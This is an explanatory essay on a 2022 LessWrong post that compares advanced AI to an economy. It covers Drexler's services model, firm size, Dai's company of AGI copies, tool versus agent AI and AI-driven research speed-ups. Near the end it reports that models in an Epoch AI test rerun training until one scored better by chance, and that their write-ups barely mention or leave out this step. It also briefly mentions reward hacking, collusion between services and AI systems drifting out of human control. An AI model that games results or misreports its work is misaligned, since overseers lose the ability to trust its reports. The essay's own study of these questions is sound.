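# "The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems": the 2022 LessWrong post and its argument

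## What the post says and the model it explains

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how AI could reach general intelligence without any single system having it. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In Drexler's model, the intelligence belongs to a large collection of AI services as a whole. Each service does a particular task for someone, and some services build new ones.

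The report is hard to take in as a whole. On 15 November 2022, Rose Hadshar and TJ (username particlemania) tried to make it easier with a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. "The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems" proposes that anyone who wants to see why CAIS might be right should picture an economy instead of a rational agent.

Most of the ideas come from TJ, a former Research Scholar at FHI. *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, which introduces the sequence that the post opens, says that TJ did the thinking mainly in 2020 and 2021 and that Rose joined in 2022 for the writing. TJ and Rose thank Drexler, among others, for many conversations.

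The post leaves open the hardest question about its analogy, which is whether specialised services would keep their advantage over one general system at any level of intelligence. It twice refers the reader to a part 2 on this question, but part 2 never seems to have appeared. The sequence contains only the first post, and LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, the forum's running list of posts on the subject, still had no second part in June 2026. rosehadshar had published about twenty posts on other subjects by November 2025. The nearest thing to a sequel is a separate piece by TJ from August 2023, on choosing between design paradigms for AI. The post has 28 points and no comments, compared with 123 points and 77 comments for Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's report.

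### The agent that improves itself

The analogy is hard to understand without knowing the view of the future Drexler was writing against. That view goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, notably Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), explored a version centred on a goal-directed agent.

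In that version, a single AI system reaches some level of capability. Staying in existence, gathering resources and becoming smarter are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal, so the system works on improving its own design. Each improvement makes it better at designing, and the process repeats until its abilities far exceed those of its makers. A system of this kind, which pursues its own goals across all domains, is a unitary agent.

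Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen but denies that it requires an all-purpose agent. People give two reasons for thinking such an agent is almost unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI would turn into an agent more or less by itself. Drexler replies that AI improves through research and development, which many separate systems can share. The second is that an all-purpose agent would be too valuable for anyone to resist building. Drexler replies that people could get whatever they wanted from the agent as services, with less difficulty and less risk.

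Both replies rest on the idea that people know only one high-level intelligence, the human mind, so when they imagine an intelligent machine they tend to supply the rest of the mind too: an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience and wants things. Drexler thinks engineers can separate these traits. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and experts intelligent for what they can do. Learning and competence go together in people, but a developer can train a model on data pooled from many sources, freeze it, and release a version that learns nothing more. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler for over a decade, notes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) that Drexler can seem "almost triggered" by talk of "the AI", as though there must be one. Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler as claiming only that AI can transform the world without agents,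 not that agents are impossible.

### Services, and services that make them

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, perception and route planning are services to other parts of the car. LessWrong's definition is narrower because it requires limits on the results, resources and time. Some of what an intelligent system does may serve no outside client, and Drexler would go back to describing those cases in terms of goals and utility functions (numerical scores for how much a system prefers each outcome).

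This definition is broad because it defines a service by its function and leaves open how the system works inside. Most of the case for safety therefore depends on the limits.

Language translation is the clearest example of them. The system receives a text, produces a translation, and the task ends. A very good translator might need enormous knowledge, and Drexler lists psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering. It could know more about the world than any person does. But if its developers train it for quality and low running cost, training directs all of its computation towards translation, and a plan for the future of the world would serve no purpose. On this account, great knowledge does not by itself produce strategic behaviour.

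Building the translator is a second service that also has an end point. The translator does not need to contain the tools for developing AI, just as a car does not need to contain a car factory. Keeping the two separate lets developers spend far more computing power on building the system than it will need in use, and test a fixed version before releasing it.

Translation is also an especially favourable example. Unlike running a laboratory for a year, it has a clear input and a clear output, and the system does not have to act on the world in between. For big jobs, Drexler proposes breaking the work into smaller tasks and having some services coordinate the others, as organisations do with people.

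The services are *comprehensive* because they include the service of developing new services. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. Drexler identifies general intelligence with this open-ended ability to add capabilities, which belongs to the pool of systems as a whole, so no single system needs to have it.

The argument that such a pool could improve very fast assumes that advances in AI allow people to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do themselves, so advances in AI would speed up all of AI research, including the research that produces the next advances. Drexler could already point to small cases from 2017, in which programs searched for better neural network designs, although people still had to define which designs to search.

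If the first line is true, the rest follows. But the three lines don't establish how many systems will do the work, since one giant system that automated every research task would satisfy them equally well. To settle that, Drexler needs the further claim that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires competence at everything. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a general system would be worse at any of these jobs.

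The model includes agents as products. People will want some systems that plan and act in the world, and the development services can supply them, preferably as stable agents with a definite task. The process of improving AI can produce such agents without needing an agent to direct it. Drexler does not promise that this makes the world safe. The same services would make a dangerous agent easier to build, and Drexler thinks it likely that somebody will build one unless others actively prevent it. Drexler also sees "no bright line" between the safe services and the unsafe agents, and combinations of harmless services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

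Drexler offers the model both as a description of how developers build AI and as advice to keep building it that way, which affects how it can be tested. A world full of open-ended agents would count against the description, but it might only show that nobody took the advice. Drexler has since kept to his main position in a 2023 review of the report in light of language models and in a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which treats intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". Cotton-Barratt, though sympathetic, includes the question of when people would want agents anyway among the topics Drexler has said little about.

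### From services to an economy

Hadshar and TJ get from this model to the economy in four steps.

1. People want the economy, meaning all the production, trade and consumption of goods and services, to serve human needs and preferences. To some extent it does.
2. People want the same from advanced AI. If AI turns out well, it will be doing the same kind of job as the economy.
3. Whether or not it turns out well, advanced AI will probably become so entangled with the economy that the two are hard to tell apart.
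4. It is therefore reasonable to picture advanced AI as an economy, and to use what is known about economies to reason about the forces that will shape it.

The first two steps are weaker than the third. They concern what people want, and a shared purpose is weak evidence of a shared structure. A bicycle and a railway both move people, but nobody would study one to learn how the other works. In the third step, if firms buy and sell AI, then costs, prices and competition will affect which systems they build, so economics is an obvious place to look for guidance. But this applies just as much to a world in which one company sells the output of one enormous system, because economics also covers monopoly.

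The four steps justify using economics but don't establish which kind of economy to expect. For that, Hadshar and TJ look to the present economy, where no global monopoly provides everything because, they say, specialisation is efficient. Applied to AI, this reasoning leads to Drexler's many services rather than the unitary agent. Hadshar and TJ then extend the comparison to other parts of the model.

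| In the economy | In advanced AI, on the CAIS model |
|---|---|
| One global monopoly | A unitary agent |
| Firms and the services they sell | AI services, each with its own task |
| Investment in research and development | Recursive improvement, through services that automate AI research |
| Consumers | Users, both people and other AI services |
| Regulators | Security services that validate, monitor and audit |
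| Manipulation of consumers | Seductive and addictive services |

Hadshar and TJ consider the third and fourth rows the most important. The third replaces a machine that rewrites itself with the much more familiar idea of an industry that keeps reinvesting its gains in research. Growth of that kind can still be explosive, but the improvement is spread over many systems rather than concentrated in one.

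The fourth row describes how people relate to AI systems. If AI systems are seen as agents, the natural relationship is between a human principal who gives instructions and an AI agent that may not follow them faithfully. In an economy, the natural relationship is between consumers and producers, and many consumers are also producers. For example, a translation service might buy the output of a speech recognition service. Hadshar and TJ say they do not know whether this difference matters in theory, since it may be possible to redescribe either relationship as the other. They think the consumer-producer view could help with cases that involve many people and many AI systems.

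They only sketch the last two rows. Governments regulate firms to limit externalities, the harms that a trade does to people outside it, and in the CAIS model a network of security services has that role. Drexler even proposes that such services could contain superintelligent agents that arrive later. The comparison is loose here, because a government has powers that no firm has, while the security services are just more AI services. Firms also already profit from manipulation, by steering what their customers choose, and AI services could do it better. Hadshar and TJ see a rough match with reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Picturing AI as an economy is therefore not reassuring in itself. They point out that Andrew Critch's "production web", a scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with each other and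 drift out of human control, starts from much the same picture.

### Other roots of the model

Hadshar and TJ call the economy one "generative intuition" for CAIS, meaning an idea that could lead a person to much of the model, and they mention others. For example, Jan Kulveit traces CAIS to ways of thinking in engineering and physics, where things change gradually, and contrasts it with theories of agents, which feel closer to mathematics and its discrete symbols. Hadshar and TJ take no position on whether anyone held the view of the self-improving agent as they state it, but Drexler calls the assumption behind it widespread.

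They believe economies played some part in how Drexler came to the idea, though they don't offer a history of it. As evidence, they cite a paper he wrote with Mark Miller three decades earlier, *Markets and Computation* (1988), a chapter in *The Ecology of Computation*.

Miller and Drexler wanted actual markets inside computers, rather than an analogy as an aid to thought. In the design they sketch in *Markets and Computation*, processor time and storage have owners, who charge the programs that use them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a royalty. The final user pays for everything. A programmer doesn't need to write a general rule for sharing out the machine, because each program can compare the price of what it uses with the price of what it sells. They call such systems "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace.

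The chapter also contains an early form of the idea that became CAIS. Miller and Drexler suggest that human society may be the most intelligent system known, although society as a whole typically has no goals. They propose measuring its intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve for the individuals who set them, and how quickly and efficiently it does so. By that measure, a market can be highly intelligent without having goals of its own. Drexler made nearly the same claim about AI services in 2019.

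Miller and Drexler are careful to list ways in which software differs from human workers. A program can copy a specialist almost instantly, for example, and dismiss the copies without hurting anyone. They concede that their case "cannot rest on analogy alone", because the traders in human markets are intelligent and the programs of 1988 were not. They also do not expect programs to trade for every job, because for small enough jobs the costs of negotiating, accounting and building trust exceed any possible gain. They take up the economist Ronald Coase's question of why firms exist if markets work so well, and conclude that computers, like human economies, would contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

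## Why the economy is not one firm, and whether that carries over to AI

Hadshar and TJ call specialisation efficient because buying from a specialist is often cheaper than doing the work yourself. A family business doesn't make its own smartphones, and a big company doesn't hire engineers to build a private search engine. Similarly, an AI service that needs a translation will buy one if that costs less than learning to translate.

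They also name a force that pushes the other way. There are economies of scope when one producer can make two things for less than two separate producers would spend. If C(a, b) is the cost of producing a and b together, and C(a) and C(b) are the costs of producing each alone, the condition is:

C(a, b) < C(a) + C(b)

Their example is a petrol station that also sells snacks. Suppose the petrol station alone costs 100 a day to run, a shop alone costs 40, and the two together cost 115, a saving of 25, because they share a site and a cashier.

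If savings like this went on forever, one company would eventually own everything. Hadshar and TJ think the savings run out because coordination costs grow with the size of an organisation. Past some point, separate firms that respond to prices do better than one headquarters that has to collect and send out all the information.

### How coordination costs limit a firm

A toy model, invented here for illustration, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that each activity a firm adds to its first one saves s, that each pair of activities inside the firm costs k to coordinate, and that trade between firms costs nothing. A firm with n activities makes n − 1 savings and has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Its net gain over n separate firms is therefore:

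(n − 1)s − kn(n − 1)/2 = (n − 1)(s − kn/2)

The table shows the net gain when s is 10.

| Activities in the firm | k = 2 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 38 |
| 10 | 0 | 81 |
| 50 | −1,960 | 245 |
| 100 | −8,910 | 0 |

When k is 2, the gain peaks at five or six activities and vanishes at ten. A firm with ten activities would do better to split into two firms of five, which would gain 20 each. If coordination becomes ten times cheaper, the gain peaks at about fifty activities and vanishes at a hundred. If coordination costs nothing, there is no limit on the firm's size.

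In this argument, the size of firms depends on the ratio of s to k. AI could change both, so the argument doesn't rule out a giant firm. Hadshar and TJ mention that an AI system might suddenly gain economies of scope past some threshold of capability, which is one of the topics they left for part 2.

The model's result also depends on the assumption that every pair of activities has to coordinate directly. A headquarters can instead deal with each unit separately. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that n units then need only n links to the centre, instead of n(n − 1) links to each other. If each link to the centre costs 2, the net gain is 8n − 10, which keeps rising as n grows, so any limit on size has to come from something else, such as how much information the headquarters can take in.

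Trade between firms takes effort too, so the size of firms depends on how much harder it is to coordinate two activities inside one firm than to arrange a deal between two. AI could make both easier. If it helps both equally, firms might stay about the size they are.

### Drexler's case for dividing the work

Drexler has an argument for specialisation that doesn't depend on firms. He points out that organisations today can do things no individual can, by giving people different work. This works because subjects such as organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, as they must because people learn slowly. Drexler thinks that similar considerations apply to machines, and that loosely connected subjects should be learned by separate training processes running in parallel.

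He says much the same about doing the work. Building and running a chemical plant takes several of these skills, but the person who coordinates the specialists needs only a little of what each knows. Merging the chemist's daily work with the accountant's would bring little benefit, even for a mind without human limits on how much it can take in. A single system that did the whole job would need the same divisions inside it, where they would be harder to see.

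His most striking evidence is a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It contained thousands of small "expert" networks, all built alike, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them these roles. The design increased the model's capacity up to a thousandfold with little extra computation, because most of the experts were inactive at any moment.

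This is good evidence that dividing the work is efficient, but it doesn't show that AI will be like an economy of many firms. The experts were all parts of one network. Drexler also cites Adam Smith's pin-makers, who specialised while working for the same employer. Specialisation explains why there are different jobs, but not why different firms do them. Hadshar and TJ need coordination costs to explain that. Drexler accepts that accelerating progress could lead to strong centralisation, and he doesn't think it would change the nature of the research tasks.

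Drexler also expects diminishing returns from broadening one system to cover all human knowledge. But *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks.

Dividing work among specialists makes it necessary to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space, with each service close to the tasks it does well. A system with a new task would look up the nearest service. When he wrote, search methods could already find the hundred nearest points among more than ten million in milliseconds, and Alibaba used one to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. This would remove much of the work of finding a supplier, but a single giant company could use the same method to find its own internal services.

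### Other reasons there is no global monopoly

The absence of a global monopoly is weaker evidence than it looks that a monopoly isn't the most efficient arrangement, because several other things could each prevent one. Competition law blocks some mergers, and rival states are unlikely to let one foreign company run their economies. Every large firm so far has also depended on human managers, who can pay attention to only so much, a limit that AI managers might not have.

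*How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2019), gives a reason to doubt that the law explains most of why the economy is not one firm. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few enormous firms, but according to Hanson most scholars today don't think firms would become huge even without regulation. Some laws favour big firms. For example, governments tax exchanges between firms but not within them, and complying with regulation has fixed costs that a big firm can spread more widely.

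Hanson uses this history to defend Drexler. He calls a task lumpy if splitting it among several suppliers would be very inefficient. Firms tend to make a thing themselves when it has to fit closely with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Otherwise, Hanson says, smaller tends to be more efficient.

Drexler's critics think AI tasks will be harder to divide than he expects. Richard Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient, which is an argument from economies of scope. Peter McCluskey used the example of searching for a cancer cure. Drexler would have people break the problem into smaller goals and check each one. McCluskey thought this might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with giving the whole problem to an agent.

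Hanson answers that people have long overestimated how easy it is to run huge firms, and that beginning programmers make the same mistake about large unstructured software. This track record should lower confidence in a single giant system. But the evidence comes from firms that people had to manage and software that people had to understand, and Hanson doesn't estimate how lumpy any particular AI task is.

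Looking at what happened to firms as coordination became easier may be more useful. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Companies that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. This pattern matches the toy model, in which firms get bigger when k falls but more than one remains. Information technology is probably not the only cause, since private equity firms have also been buying and combining small businesses.

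### A company staffed by copies

The most serious objection to this part of Hadshar and TJ's argument comes from Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), published three years earlier. Dai considered what would happen if a company's workers were all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems able to do any intellectual work a person can, and all wanted what the chief executive wanted.

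Dai argues that many industries already favour size, because of fixed costs and network effects, but that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than headcount. Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things. For example, employers have to monitor their staff, and managers hide information that would make them look bad. Workers who share a goal can ask each other for the truth. Without these costs, companies could grow much larger, and Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

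The same reasoning applies to trade between companies. Suppose that a monopolist makes a component for 10 and charges 16, and that another company could get 14 of value from it. The second company doesn't buy, so the two lose the 4 they could have shared. The seller can't solve this by asking the buyer what the component is worth, because the buyer has a reason to understate it. If the two companies merge and their workers share a goal, one can supply the component to the other at cost. Dai's title mentions only scale, but a merger like this one, across different industries, also involves scope.

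In a long exchange in the comments under Dai's post, Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AGIs that do what their overseers want, but pointed out that shared goals don't remove every difficulty of coordination. Copies of an AGI in different places would know different things and might have different skills. When Shah worked at large companies, coordination was difficult because the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not because people's goals conflicted. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might not have been worth the effort.

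Dai answered with Hanson's idea that a merged company could let each division operate like a separate firm, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordinating the divisions would help. The divisions wouldn't need to know the whole plan, so the effort of communicating it wouldn't stop the company from growing.

Shah replied that such divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose the information it gets from seeing which firms fail. Dai said the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones that lost money. Shah thought this was a good point but said that a division with a monopoly in its field might have no replacement. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest were a much bigger problem than the others. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had once said that people with identical values can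 still coordinate badly, and hadn't answered when Dai asked why.

The divisions idea is a strong answer as far as ownership goes. If a merged company can copy the arrangements of separate ones, it shouldn't do much worse than they do, provided that its headquarters knows when to leave the divisions alone. But Hadshar and TJ treat a global monopoly as the economic equivalent of a unitary agent, and a monopoly organized this way would not be much like one. It would have many units with their own tasks and accounts, which is close to CAIS with a single owner.

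The workers could also specialise. Dai contrasts AGIs with emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. A company that picked the best emulation for each job would have staff with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could probably learn different jobs and keep the same goal. Another commenter noted that Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. All of this depends on Dai's assumption that developers can give AGIs a lasting shared goal.

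It doesn't apply directly to Drexler's services, because each is built for its own task. Shah said the services would probably have conflicts of interest with one another, as human firms do. Dai took this as a reason to expect competition to push the world from CAIS towards AGI. Shah thought it didn't affect the main argument for CAIS, which in Shah's view is that services are easier to build.

They also disagreed about whether anything would stop such a company. Shah expected competition law to prevent it. Dai suspected the law might not cover a merger of monopolies in different industries, since it wouldn't reduce competition in any of them. Another commenter thought the US government is about ten years behind technology, which is long enough for a company to become too powerful to regulate. Shah agreed to qualify the claim.

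Dai also expected some governments to put their whole economies under one AGI and outcompete the rest. Shah doubted this, because countries with inefficient economies don't usually disappear. Dai replied that military rivalry and the desire for power would still favour centralisation. Dai recalled that many people in the West once supported central planning because the Soviet economy looked as though it might overtake theirs. Dai admitted that the episode was also a warning about using theory to predict the future.

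### Whether a centre could know enough

Even if everyone shared the same goals, a central planner would lack the knowledge to run an economy. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people and can never be collected in one place. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what the neighbours like, but much of this kind of knowledge is hard to put into words or goes out of date before it reaches a planner. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it. Hadshar and TJ make the same point when they say that price signals convey information more efficiently than a central office does.

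Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, and by letting one decision-maker process far more of that data. Walmart's headquarters can now learn from its tills much of what only a shopkeeper used to know.

Their model compares headquarters owning the assets, such as a chain's cafés, with local managers owning them. If local knowledge can't be moved, the managers should own the assets. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain.

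If the knowledge can be moved, the answer depends on how much there is to gain from central direction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α for the share of the ordinary return that the manager could get without headquarters. With N managers, and a headquarters that can process only K of their assets at a time, central ownership is certain to be better when:

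λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For example, suppose there are a hundred cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of ten cafés, central direction has to multiply returns by about 12 before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all hundred, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local. AI still handles rare situations badly, and a rover on Mars often has to act before a signal could travel to Earth and back. They expect such cases to become less common as AI improves, and conclude that AI capable of all human cognitive work would lead to significantly more centralisation.

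That conclusion depends on K growing faster than N. The cafés would have AI too, and might use it to change their menus every hour and negotiate separately with each supplier, which would give headquarters much more to track. If the number of things to track grows as fast as the capacity to track them, N/K stays at ten and the threshold at about 12. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that machines will multiply the situations a planner has to consider, but their formula treats N as fixed. The model is also about who owns assets and makes decisions, so a headquarters that owned every café could still run them with a thousand specialised AI services.

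Hadshar returned to the question in 2025, after a reader said that Hadshar's article on AI and the concentration of power had left out Dai's argument. Hadshar was "fairly unsure" that the argument was right, partly because of Drexler's case for specialised systems and partly because of how AI was developing at the time. Hadshar also doubted that removing coordination costs would let firms grow forever, because other costs might limit larger firms. An economy run by copies of one system might also be less inventive, and all the copies would share the same flaws.

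If one AI system runs the whole economy, all of it shares that system's flaws. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in any given year. With one system, everything fails about once a century. With ten independent systems that each run a tenth of the economy, the average loss is the same, but the chance that they all fail in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Society therefore has a good reason to want several systems. One company might still take over, though, because a company that saves money every year by using a single system can beat its rivals long before that system fails.

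Hadshar added that even if Dai is right, economies of scale would lead to an extreme concentration of power only if one group's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. If many countries have AI of similar quality, each might conclude that it should run its economy with a single system, and none would dominate the others.

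## Services, agents and general-purpose models

If work is divided among many AI systems, each could be a service that does its job and stops, or an agent that decides for itself what to do next. The economic analogy suggests services, but according to a well-known argument, competition would turn them into agents.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The argument is a reply to "tool AI", an idea proposed in 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. If developers built only tools, people might get most of the benefit of very capable AI without the danger of an AI that acts.

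The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that AI systems would remain tools that only advise people. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and having a person approve every action slows the work down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. Human checks can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human mistakes were deciding a growing share of games by about 2007.

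Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program learns more from the same resources if it can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data required by a fixed-size trial. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

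Gwern states that the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that the benefits of its experiments must at least make up for what is lost by running them. Hadshar and TJ's answer focuses on this kind of drawback. They say that perhaps tools do "want" to be agents, but that extra agency takes resources. A translation service could learn to find its own customers and negotiate its own contracts, but it would do better to buy that help if another service already provides it cheaply.

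Many of Gwern's examples are also choices within a narrow task, such as which part of a sentence a translation network focuses on. A system can make these choices very well without planning beyond the sentence. A self-driving car is both an agent in Gwern's sense and a service in Drexler's. Gwern makes a good case that competition favours systems that act without waiting for permission. But this doesn't show that competition favours a unitary agent, which would also need to do many different jobs more cheaply than separate systems could.

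Hadshar and TJ concede that this could happen if economies of scope suddenly grow once AI systems pass some threshold of capability. They published the post fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and general-purpose language models have since become the main test of that possibility.

### Whether many services add up to one agent

A collection of services might behave like a unitary agent even if no single service is one. Drexler says that people discussing AI safety have widely assumed that systems of rational agents behave this way, and he calls the case for it "extraordinarily weak".

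The assumption rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler answers that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no other action to be inconsistent with. A translator that turns one text into another also meets them, however much it knows. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an intelligent service to be ambitious.

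It also doesn't explain how to combine several utility functions into one, and Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to do so. For example, suppose two services rate two plans as follows.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | 3 | 1 |
| Service B | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Total with B's numbers multiplied by ten | 13 | 21 |

Multiplying all of B's numbers by ten changes none of B's choices, since B still prefers Y by the same proportion, but it changes which plan has the higher total. Neither service's behaviour shows which total is the pair's "real" goal.

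Rational agents can also reach an outcome that they all like less than another they could have reached. For example, two rival services might each spend heavily on advertising that only cancels out the other's. A single agent that owned both would save the money.

Drexler's most practical point is about the client. Someone who doubts one service can consult its competitor, or pay another service to look for faults in its plans. To model the whole collection as one agent is to assume that the client can't do this. (It also helps the client only as long as the services don't collude.)

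This shows that services *need not* form an agent, but not that they won't. Drexler accepts that such an agent could still arise, on purpose or by accident, just as evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects bad interactions between services to be routine, so researchers would have plenty of experience with them before anything worse happened.

Drexler's argument has two further gaps. First, a group can lack a true utility function and still be worth describing as if it had one. Nobody can add up the preferences of a car company's employees, but we can predict a lot of what the company does by assuming it wants to sell more cars. Second, the argument applies only to services with different utility functions. If two systems have the same utility function, the sum of the two functions ranks every plan just as each system does. The workers in Wei Dai's company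 of AGI copies share a utility function, so Drexler's argument gives no reason to think that such a company wouldn't act as a single agent.

### Recursive improvement as reinvestment

In the analogy, services that reinvest their gains in research take the place of an agent that redesigns itself. One service might write training data while others propose designs or test the results. Together they produce a new generation of models, which takes over some of their jobs. When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he pointed to language models that wrote training data for other models, and to the use of AI feedback in training.

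The speed of this process depends heavily on the jobs that AI still can't do, just as the trading firm's speed depends on its human. If AI does half of all research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Gains could therefore stay modest for a long time before becoming very rapid.

Inventing new methods may be one of the last jobs to be automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human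 technique's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only briefly, and Sol's left it out. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, still couldn't match it, so coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

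That is a single task, but other results are similar. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, although the best models did far better than the rest.

These experiments test whether one system can carry out research by itself. Drexler's model only requires AI to speed up research that people and many systems do together. The evaluator METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in autumn 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the effects add up, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without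 that help.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes AI will take over the hardest research jobs as quickly as the easier ones, and Epoch AI's experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

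AI that can't yet match human inventors is apparently already speeding up AI research. This fits reinvestment better than a story in which little happens until one system learns to redesign itself. It is much weaker evidence for a large number of specialised services, since one general model doing all the jobs could produce the same speed-up. The reinvestment METR measured also took place inside a single company.

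### What language models did to the prediction

In his 2019 report, Drexler expected training for efficiency to remove every ability that a task didn't need. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, he wrote, and an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Four years later, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In his 2023 review, Drexler compared most of the report's sections with what had happened.

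| Subject | Drexler's position in 2019 | His verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How developers build services | Specialised systems provide specialised services | Conceded: one general technology can provide many services, though developers still adapt it to particular tasks |
| Complexity | An all-purpose agent would be more complex than a set of services | Weakened "significantly (but not decisively)", because one system can have broad abilities |
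| Value of general agents | They offer nothing compelling that services don't | Services do reduce their value, but they may be easier to build than he thought, and people will probably build them |
| Many services as one agent | The two are not equivalent | Still true in the abstract, but "far from reassuring", because a language model can play the part of a dangerous agent |
| Recursive improvement | It doesn't need an agent that modifies itself | Holds so far |
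| Broad knowledge | A system can know a great deal and still stick to its task | Holds, though the methods that keep models on task are flawed |
| Coordination | Broad competence comes from coordinating narrower systems | Mostly holds: one model has many abilities, but in practice people combine models with tools and with each other |

Drexler concluded that his abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, because he defines a service by what it does. A general model that translates a document is therefore providing a translation service. In his words, "Generality facilitates specialization." This is a fair defence of the definition, but it makes his abstract model harder to test, because almost any use of any system would count as a service.

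General-purpose models also weaken one of Drexler's arguments for safety, that a system can't make dangerous plans if it never learned to plan. A general model translating a document may have that ability without using it, so people have to rely on training and instructions to keep it to its task.

Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, also from 2023, illustrates the economic side of this with hypothetical figures. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly down the list. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each additional task adds only $1 billion. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost about $1.1 trillion, compared with $100 trillion from scratch.

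This is the sudden gain from generality that Hadshar and TJ had conceded was possible. Barnett thought it could make automation happen in one large step, contrary to Robin Hanson's prediction, although real models become more general by degrees. It also implies that only a few companies will make the leading general models. The fixed costs are very high, and Barnett expected a company whose model was a hundred times behind the leader's to have almost no customers.

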